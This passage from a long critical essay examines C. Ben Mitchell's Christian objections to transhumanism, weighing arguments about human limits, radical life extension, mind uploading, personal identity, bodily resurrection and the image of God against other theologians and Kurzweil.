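Correctly identifying someone's motive does not answer her argument. If a scientist cured cancer because she hated her own body, the cure would be just as good. Mitchell's diagnosis also fits some of its targets badly. Religion News Service's *Should we live to be 500?* (2018) quotes Aubrey de Grey, who hopes to repair the damage of ageing, on the "ghastly period of decrepitude, disease, dependence and debilitation" that comes before death. De Grey hates what ageing does to people, which is hard to describe as self-loathing. Warwick did lament a limitation, but he sounded more excited than ashamed. A transhumanist could also question the motives of the other side, and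 say that people who praise limits they cannot escape are only consoling themselves.

Motive matters more if people want something technology cannot supply. Two theologians argue this way, according to Just. Todd Daly, drawing on Karl Barth, holds that changing the body will never quiet the soul's fear of death. Gilbert Meilaender thinks that human beings long for God, and that no amount of this life could satisfy that longing. If they are right, someone who seeks five hundred years to stop being afraid will be disappointed. But that is no reason to refuse a person who wants thirty more years to finish her work and see her grandchildren grow up.

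Mitchell was speaking to future pastors, and his warning is sensible advice for them. A Christian who wants an implant may well ask whether she has come to despise her body. The warning is much weaker as a reply to Kurzweil, who could say that he doesn't despise his body and continue as before.

### Which limits are good?

Mitchell's case therefore depends on the claim that human limits are worth keeping. In the 2016 essay he put these limits under one heading, "limited and fallen". He wrote that people can be in only one place at a time, have finite strength, intelligence and memory, die, and sometimes choose what harms themselves and others. But this heading covers different kinds of limit. Even a sinless creature could be in only one place at a time, while Christians do not think people should be content with a tendency to do harm. Mitchell wants doctors to fight disease, so he must count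 it as damage, but he does not say how to tell which of the other limits are worth keeping.

Mitchell's use of Babel makes it even less clear where he draws the line. He mentions chemotherapy, heart bypass surgery and organ transplants as ways in which people have become masters of their own fate, and then writes, "The tower grows taller." He plainly does not want hospitals to stop transplanting organs, but if transplants are part of the tower, the image doesn't help readers tell which technologies go too far.

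Death is the hardest limit to classify. Just reports that Brent Waters calls mortality a necessary feature of being a creature made by a good God, and says that people who consent to it affirm God's goodness. Other Christians regard physical death as a result of human sin. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Life Extension from Legend to Laboratory* (2006) observes that this view would not rule out using genetics to fight ageing, because believers may use medicine against the effects of the fall. Mitchell's phrase "limited, mortal creatures" is closer to Waters's view, but his welcome for a longer lifespan fits the other view better. Waters, however, accepts longer life as a by-product of medicine and objects only to making it the goal.

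Mitchell's 2004 standard of restoring what God originally made is little help here. Stephen Williams, a theologian who opposes radical life extension, rejects arguments based on humanity's state before the fall, because nobody knows enough about life in Eden to derive rules from it.

Being finite is also different from having any particular limit. In Genesis, Methuselah lived 969 years and was as much a creature as anyone else. A person with twice the usual memory would still forget things, depend on other people and need God. Gerald McKenny, another theologian in Just's survey, condemns the attempt to escape all limits but thinks people may "chip away" at them, including lifespan. A defender of a fixed span could cite Genesis 6, where God says that human days will be 120 years, but some interpreters take that as the time left before the Flood, and Abraham later dies at 175.

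Better reasons for keeping a limit concern what it makes possible. Meilaender argues that a human life has a shape, in which people grow up, raise or teach the next generation, and then make way for it. Endless youth would distort that shape, and people who never had to leave might stop having children. This argument gives Mitchell's example of a 450-year marriage some of the force it lacked. First Things' *Transhuman Transcendence* suggests a possible boundary between helping more people live as long as some already do and raising the maximum lifespan, which is a new kind of aim. Mitchell's "significant number of years" could fall on either side of it. These considerations do not justify a ban, and Meilaender sees nothing wrong in principle with slowing ageing.

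Other Southern Baptists have objected to the pursuit of living forever. Pew Research Center's *Religious Leaders' Views on Radical Life Extension* (2013) quotes Albert Mohler, president of the seminary where Mitchell later lectured, calling the effort to put off death forever "an act of defiance". Jeffrey Riley of New Orleans Baptist Theological Seminary expected his church to accept gradual gains that let people go on flourishing and to oppose anything presented as "never dying". This closely matches Mitchell's position in 2008. But repeated ten-year gains could add up to a thousand years without anyone claiming immortality at any step.

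Mitchell's argument about sin is stronger. He observes that people cannot foresee every result of their choices because their knowledge is limited. That alone might be a reason to make them cleverer, but a cleverer person with the same greed or cruelty could do more harm. This is a reason to be careful about who gains new powers and how fast, whether or not the old limits were good.

### Sabbaths, suppers and refusals

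Most of Mitchell's practical advice concerns phones and screens. In 2008 he recommended a "technological Sabbath", a regular time to unplug and be with family, friends and neighbours. He borrowed the term "focal practices" from the philosopher Albert Borgmann for activities that form people's sense of who they are. His examples were baptism and the Lord's Supper, where Christians eat and drink together in person. He told churches to prepare to reject some technologies for the sake of the gospel and community. He suspected that routine use of PowerPoint gave congregations "evangelical attention deficit syndrome", though he admitted that he often used it in class.

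Southern Seminary reports that in the lectures Mitchell suggested technology-free zones for conversation and told students to slow down and savour their studies. He also warned against treating efficiency as the highest good. The 2016 essay includes a joke with the same point, about a wife who tells her husband on their fiftieth anniversary how efficient he has been.

Mitchell recommends a list by the Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry as "a good place to begin" when deciding what to refuse. Berry wanted a new tool to be cheaper than the old one, to do clearly better work, and to come from a small local shop that would repair it. A heart pacemaker fails several of these tests, but Mitchell would surely not give it up. Berry's last test, that a tool should not disrupt anything good that already exists, including family and community, is more useful here. People could apply it to a drug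 that made lives four times longer.

The Sabbath advice applies less well to alterations of the body, because no one can take a weekly rest from an edited gene as they can from a phone. Mitchell's 2004 conditions for soldiers, that a change be reversible and not heritable, are a better guide to such alterations.

### Christian transhumanists

Some Christians accept much of what Mitchell says about human makers but view transhumanism more favorably. Micah Redding, a pastor's son from the Churches of Christ, founded the Christian Transhumanist Association in 2013, according to Christianity Today's *Can Anti-Aging Treatments Offer Abundant Life?*. He cites hospitals named after St Thomas and St Mary as evidence that Christians have long seen science and technology as part of their mission to heal. Ashcraft's *'Christian transhumanist' engages scientists about the future* quotes him saying he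 does not want humans "becoming God" and does not think these technologies would make anyone immortal. He wants people to use them to extend life and radically improve health and relationships.

At the association's first conference, in 2018, the Presbyterian pastor Neal Locke retold an old sermon story about a man on his roof in a flood who turns away a truck, a boat and a helicopter because he trusts God to save him. The man drowns, and in heaven God tells him that he sent all three. The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks that trusting God means refusing medicine, but Mitchell does not think that. Rescue would also have left the man as human and as mortal as before.

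Russell Moore, who then led the Southern Baptists' ERLC, told Religion News Service that a Christian transhumanist society made no more sense than a society of "carnivorous" vegans. He argued that the Bible's story begins with humanity in God's image and continues through the incarnation, so transcending humanity contradicts it "at every point". He added that scripture teaches people how to transcend death, but that technology is not the way.

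Moore's argument works against people who want to stop being human or to abolish death. Redding says he wants neither, and his hopes for longer and healthier lives overlap with those Mitchell called hopeful in 2008. Their disagreement is partly about a word and partly about how far the mission to heal extends. Hospitals named after saints cannot settle the second question, because their founders were treating the sick. Holy Post's *Should Christians Seek Eternal Life Through Technology?* attributes to the investor Peter Thiel and his circle the suggestion that technology may be how God keeps the promise of eternal life. Moore's objection applies much more directly to that view than to Redding's.

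## Leaving the body behind: the 2022 essay

Mitchell wrote "The Frailties of Embodied Existence" while he was the main caregiver for his 88-year-old father, who had dementia and several other illnesses. The essay was his contribution to an exchange run by the Henry Center at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School. Nathan Barczi, a Presbyterian pastor, set the topic in *Can reflection on transhumanism help refine our understanding of the imago Dei?* Mitchell answered that it can, mainly by showing what the image of God is not.

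### What he grants

Mitchell begins with the views he shares with his "transhumanist friends". He wants to relieve pain as much as they do. He observes that a golf ball to the temple or a spore of anthrax can kill a person, and that even without such accidents, memory and intelligence usually fade with age. He thinks it would be "ludicrous" for an essay published online to deny the benefits of technology. He even asks why anyone would not want to live forever if the life were healthy and meaningful.

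These concessions fit badly with the essay's closing charge of "pathological self-loathing", because a man who watches his father's mind fail and knows he carries his father's genes has an obvious reason to want a sturdier brain.

Mitchell also cautions that more of a good thing is not always better, and he doubts that displaced people and suffering migrants long for life extension. He is probably right about the migrants, but their more urgent needs don't show that a longer life would be bad once those needs were met.

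Mitchell then lists five questions from his friend Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, but says he does not intend to engage with them. Would twenty more years bring proportionately more pleasure? Could life be serious without death? Do beauty and love depend on not lasting? Would immortals pursue what is noble and holy? Is immortality a kind of oblivion? Kass answers them in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things, and argues that mortality is a blessing to each individual. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games, and he finds Homer's gods shallow because nothing is ever at stake for them.

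Mitchell does not say why he leaves the questions alone, but a Christian has a good reason to. Kass says he is arguing from natural reason, apart from any question of life after death. If a life without death would be frivolous and incapable of nobility, life in heaven would seem to be so too. Kass also makes an argument that Mitchell could have used but does not list. He writes that immortals would be so unlike us that anyone who chose to become one would be choosing a great good on condition of "turning into someone else". Mitchell makes a similar charge about the body later in his essay.

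### The quarrel over "biological transhumanism"

Barczi had used "biological transhumanism" for a group of topics in the life sciences through which people gain mastery over themselves, including gene editing, research on ageing, and questions about end-of-life care. Mitchell objects that he cannot recall the phrase from transhumanist writing and did not find it in a brief internet search. He calls it a "category confusion", because transhumanists want to abolish human limits altogether, and biology is only where they start. He says being human may be enough to begin the project, which does not require anyone to stay human.

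Mitchell is right that Barczi's definition is too broad, since it would include a hospice doctor deciding when to stop treatment. But transhumanism does have a biological branch. *The Desire to Upload* (2023), a theology dissertation from Boston University, distinguishes a biological approach to longer life, which aims to reduce the effects of ageing, from a cybernetic one. Mitchell acknowledges that longevity research is part of transhumanism, yet he then describes the whole movement by its most extreme ambition. As a result, much of what he says afterwards is true of people who want to become software but doubtful when applied to other transhumanists.

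### Vitalism without a living body

In medical ethics, vitalism is the view that life is so valuable that doctors must preserve it whatever its condition. Mitchell calls transhumanism "a perverse type of vitalism". He argues that transhumanists treat life as the ultimate good and will alter anything else about the human condition to preserve it, even giving up the body for a virtual world like the one in the film *The Matrix*.

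The comparison between vitalism and uploading is strained, because a vitalist would keep an unconscious patient's body alive for years, while an uploader would discard a healthy body to keep a mind running. Mitchell moves between the two positions when he says first that transhumanists value "life" and then that they value "conscious existence". *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope* (Sloane, 2023) more accurately describes the value behind uploading as "rational cognitive agency", the ability to think, choose and act on plans.

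Nor do all transhumanists want to exist for as long as possible. Bjork (2020), in *Will Transhumanism Solve Death?*, cites a survey in which 76.2 percent of transhumanists wanted immortality. Some of those who declined it expected to be bored. Kurzweil, whom Bjork also quotes, hopes people will live "as long as we want", which he distinguishes from living forever. He seems to value choice at least as much as duration. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, quotes him as saying that the purpose of life is to evolve, which is a different goal from either.

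Mitchell's charge does fit a person who would accept any change as long as her consciousness continued. She would have to give a better reason for wanting the extra time than "more consciousness."

### A new body that is still limited

Mitchell contrasts this with the resurrection of the body. He quotes the old catechism's teaching that the chief end of human beings is to glorify God and enjoy him forever, and says that only a resurrected body makes this possible. Paul compares the present body to a tent and a clay jar, and Christians expect to leave it and receive another. Mitchell insists that the new body will remain "conditional, limited, and dependent on God" rather than become a "limitless self", and that its immortality will depend on God's will. His model is the risen Jesus, whose body he considers no less human than before.

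Finitude is distinct from mortality here, since the resurrected will not die but will still be finite. Mitchell therefore objects to how transhumanists would get endless life, not to endless life itself. He also objects to what he thinks they would do with it, which is to satisfy their own desires instead of worshipping God.

Other critics make the contrast explicit. DeLashmutt says that technology could at best postpone death, whereas Christians believe that Christ has defeated it. Bjork questions an essay by Micah Redding, the Christian transhumanist, titled "The Resurrection Is Technological". By Bjork's account, Redding argues that technology will fulfil the biblical promise to raise the dead, which goes well beyond the longer and healthier lives he has hoped for elsewhere. Bjork asks what such a promise could mean for people who died before the technology existed. He also thinks that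 immortality would not address what he considers the real problem, people's estrangement from God.

One contributor to the Henry Center exchange is sterner than Mitchell and says that suffering and death "must be our teachers". Mitchell never says this about his father's dementia, which makes his essay better.

Mitchell does not return to his father after the opening, although the case would have helped his argument. Sloane considers the similar case of his own brother Alisdair, who suffered a severe brain injury when he fell off his bicycle at eight and died shortly before his eighteenth birthday. Sloane argues that Alisdair would have been lost in an unfamiliar virtual world if someone had uploaded him as he was, and that engineers who repaired his mind first would have had to decide which abilities he ought to have.

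A transhumanist can answer that doctors would have repaired Alisdair's brain if they could, and that Mitchell would call the repair healing. Advanced dementia is a harder case, because the disease destroys what an upload would need to copy. Bjork quotes some proponents of digital survival who say that a person is really dead only when the information about him is too disordered for any technology to restore. By that standard, a man with advanced dementia is already partly dead. On Mitchell's view, he is wholly present and still bears the image of God, and God can give back what he has lost. This view gives a family a better reason to keep treating him as the same man, though the hope of recovery is only as well founded as the belief in God it depends on.

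Sloane admits that Christians have a problem of their own here. Some disability theologians, including Nancy Eiesland, object that a resurrection which erases disability also erases part of who the person was.

### The charge of inconsistency

Near the end of the essay, Mitchell writes that nobody can consistently will both "the persistence of the self" and "the annihilation of embodied existence". He does not set out the steps, but the argument seems to be this:

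1. Transhumanists want their own selves to go on existing.
2. They also want their embodied existence to end.
3. A human self is essentially embodied, so it cannot exist without a body.
4. If their embodied existence ended, their selves would end too (from 3).
5. Transhumanists therefore want two things that cannot both happen (from 1, 2 and 4).

Without premise 3, wanting to leave the body is not contradictory. Mitchell comes closest to stating that premise when he writes that the only way to be human is to be embodied. But this is a claim about being human, and a person might stop being human and still be the same self. Since Mitchell counts angels as persons, he needs to add that a human being could not survive a change into another kind of thing. He probably believes this, since he told Tennant in 2004 that human beings remain human through eternity.

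Even if premise 3 is true, "inconsistent" may be the wrong word. A sailor who sets out in a leaking boat he believes is sound is mistaken about the boat, but his desires do not contradict each other. Similarly, a transhumanist who thinks selves can exist without bodies may be making a fatal mistake, but her wishes are consistent with her beliefs.

In *What Is Your Question?*, Kurzweil (2002) observes that his body constantly replaces its particles, and compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the shape can last for years. He suggests that a person may be "a pattern of matter and energy that persists in time". If so, another medium could in principle carry the pattern. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Lorrimar quotes, holds that he survives if the process in his head and body survives, and that "the rest is mere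 jelly".

Yet Kurzweil saw a serious difficulty with this view. He imagines that someone scans him in his sleep, builds a perfect copy, and tells him in the morning that they no longer need his old body. He would object that the copy is "not me", however well it impersonates him. He then argues that replacing his parts gradually would have the same result, so it would also be the end of him. But nature already replaces his parts all the time, and he does not think that he keeps dying. He leaves the puzzle unsolved. Lorrimar reports that by 2005 he was writing that people would upload themselves gradually and never quite notice the transfer.

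Kurzweil's puzzle is a better argument against uploading than Mitchell's, because it does not depend on premise 3. The copy could have a perfect flesh-and-blood body and still be somebody else. Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist and philosopher at Millsaps College, makes a related point. According to The New Atlantis, he thinks uploading will not preserve personal identity, and he says that people who hope it will are treating the mind as separate from the body, although they are supposed to be materialists. This objection is harder for them to dismiss than Mitchell's because it identifies an inconsistency in their own beliefs. They might reply that a mind needs no soul to move to a computer, just as a song needs none to move from vinyl to tape. But two tapes can both hold the same song, while Kurzweil and his copy cannot both be Kurzweil.

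The puzzle is awkward for Christians too. If God gives a new body to a woman whose old one burned centuries ago, something has to make her the woman who died and not a replica. Many Christians would say her soul does.

### Better bodies and simulated ones

Premise 2 is false of many transhumanists. Lorrimar mentions the artist Natasha Vita-More, who gives the body a prominent place in her pictures of the transhuman future. Sloane notes that the Christian Transhumanist Association affirms the renewal of the body. Even Kurzweil, whom Lorrimar quotes, says an uploaded mind "will need a body" because so much human thinking concerns physical needs and desires.

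Barczi agrees with Mitchell about most things, but he offers a version of this objection in the exchange. In *The Goodness of Creaturely Limitations*, Barczi (2022) describes transhumanism as "allergic" to dependence and to the limits of the body. He points out that a pianist repeats her scales until she can play them without thinking, whereas the hero of *The Matrix* learns kung fu by download. But he also calls transhumanist technologies "inherently embodied", since they work on people's biology. He says that anyone who argues about which changes to allow already assumes that the body matters.

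Mitchell could reply that better bodies are only a stage on the way to leaving the body behind. Meilaender (2011) describes such a sequence when he asks whether people should overcome bodily limits first in "ageless, organic bodies" and then in virtual ones. He contrasts this with the verdict in Genesis that embodied life is "very good". Some people may well want to go from one stage to the next, but someone who wants young knees at ninety need not go on to a virtual body, and Mitchell's argument gives her no reason to refuse the knees.

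Uploading also may not end embodied existence, since the mind would still run on hardware, and Sloane observes that silicon has limits of its own. He quotes the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which calls it a "common misunderstanding" that uploads would have to be disembodied. According to the *FAQ*, they could have simulated bodies and enjoy simulated food, drink and sex.

Mitchell would surely answer that a rack of servers is not a body, since nobody can hug it and the simulated body exists only for those inside the program. This seems to fit how people ordinarily use the word, but he still has to say what a body is. He cannot simply require present human biology, because Paul calls the resurrection body "spiritual", and in the Gospels the risen Jesus eats fish but also appears in a locked room. A biologist in the Henry Center exchange, who calls Kurzweil's vision a "gnosticism for the digital age",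 says that such bodies have remarkable new abilities but are "most definitely bodies". Lorrimar, by contrast, thinks the resurrection body departs so far from present life that theologians should not dismiss uploading merely because it does too.

Lorrimar nevertheless gives Mitchell some of the best evidence for a weaker form of premise 3. She reports research suggesting that abstract thought grows out of bodily experience. For example, people say that prices climb because they have watched the level rise as they filled a glass. She concludes that a computer's mind could not really be a human mind, "because human minds come in human bodies". However, an uploaded person might keep the old metaphors from memory, much as people who lose their hearing late in life usually keep their speech. The research suggests that a mind needs a body to become human, but it does not settle whether the mind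 must keep a body to stay human. Lorrimar does not think theology rules out uploading.

### Souls between death and resurrection

Mitchell's fellow Christians have their own reason to doubt premise 3. Christians have traditionally believed that the soul survives death and waits for the resurrection without a body. The philosopher John W. Cooper is a prominent modern defender of this "intermediate state". Mitchell cites 2 Corinthians 5 for its promise of a heavenly dwelling, but in the same chapter Paul says he would rather be away from the body and at home with the Lord. If the Christian dead are with God now and have no bodies, a human self can exist without one, and the charge of inconsistency fails.

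Mitchell does not discuss the intermediate state in the essay. He could deny that it exists, but he would then be rejecting what a great many Christians believe about their dead parents. Sloane, who thinks that human beings are wholly physical, is not persuaded that there is an intermediate state.

Mitchell could instead say that a soul without a body is incomplete and that only God can sustain it. Paul does say that he does not want to be "unclothed". This position seems the most natural one for Mitchell, but it weakens premise 3, because a self could then exist without a body, though not as it should. A person who chose that condition would be unwise but not inconsistent.

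He might also say that a brain scan copies information but not the soul. This would be a serious objection to uploading for anyone who believes in souls, but it would depend on the division between soul and body that Mitchell criticizes when he writes that Western dualism has corrupted Christian thinking.

Sloane considers whether a Christian could treat uploading as a man-made intermediate state, somewhere to wait for the resurrection. He rejects the idea because in Christian tradition God creates that state, and its happiness consists in being with him. An upload would live under rules written by the flawed people who built the system. This objection works whether or not selves need bodies, and an atheist who distrusts technology companies could share much of it.

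### Could technology remove the image?

In his 2022 essay, Mitchell holds both that the image of God is a status independent of ability and that embodiment is necessary for it. If a man uploaded his mind and survived, either he would lose the image along with his body, and technology would have stripped him of something God conferred, or he would keep it, and embodiment would not be necessary. Mitchell had admitted in 2004 that he did not know whether anyone could alter the image, and he does not settle the question in the later essay.

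Mitchell's best answer is probably that the man does not survive uploading. The process would kill someone who bore the image of God and leave behind a program that never had it, just as an officer who dies in battle is not demoted and a mannequin in his uniform does not hold his rank. But this answer works only if the upload is not the man, so Mitchell would first have to solve Kurzweil's puzzle. Gradual replacement is the hardest version because there is no obvious moment at which the man dies.

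Another reply in the Henry Center exchange, apparently by the theologian Stephen Williams, is more definite. He says that a transhuman could not bear the image, because the image belongs to beings who have dominion over other creatures, share Adam's condition and are called to salvation in Christ. He leaves open whether extinct human relatives or extraterrestrials might qualify. But he assumes that the transhuman is a new species that people have constructed. A woman who acquires one implant after another starts out as a daughter of Adam, and he does not say when God would stop calling her to salvation. This omission matters because he also says that the lowliest human being has infinitely greater worth than anything belonging to the transhuman, so anyone who wrongly classed her as transhuman would do her a terrible injustice.

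In *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, Mercer (2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He recalls Paul's dispute with Christians who wanted Gentile converts to be circumcised. Paul won, and the church stopped requiring an altered body for a right relationship with God. Mercer thinks a faith that flexible might also include cyborgs, superintelligent machines and uploaded minds. God could be creating them through human inventors, and they might be able to accept his grace. He leaves open whether they would have free will or be fallen.

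The analogy only partly supports Mercer's argument. Paul's Gentiles were already human and already had bodies, so the dispute was about circumcision, not whether believers need bodies. Mercer concedes that the wider question needs more work. His argument is more persuasive for the woman with many implants, since it is hard to see why God would exclude her because her body had been altered.

Mitchell's own premises support the same conclusion in her case, since she still has a body. He can be much less sure about an upload. He admits that he does not know whether the image can be altered, so he would have some reason to hesitate before switching off an upload that woke up with his father's memories and asked for him by name.
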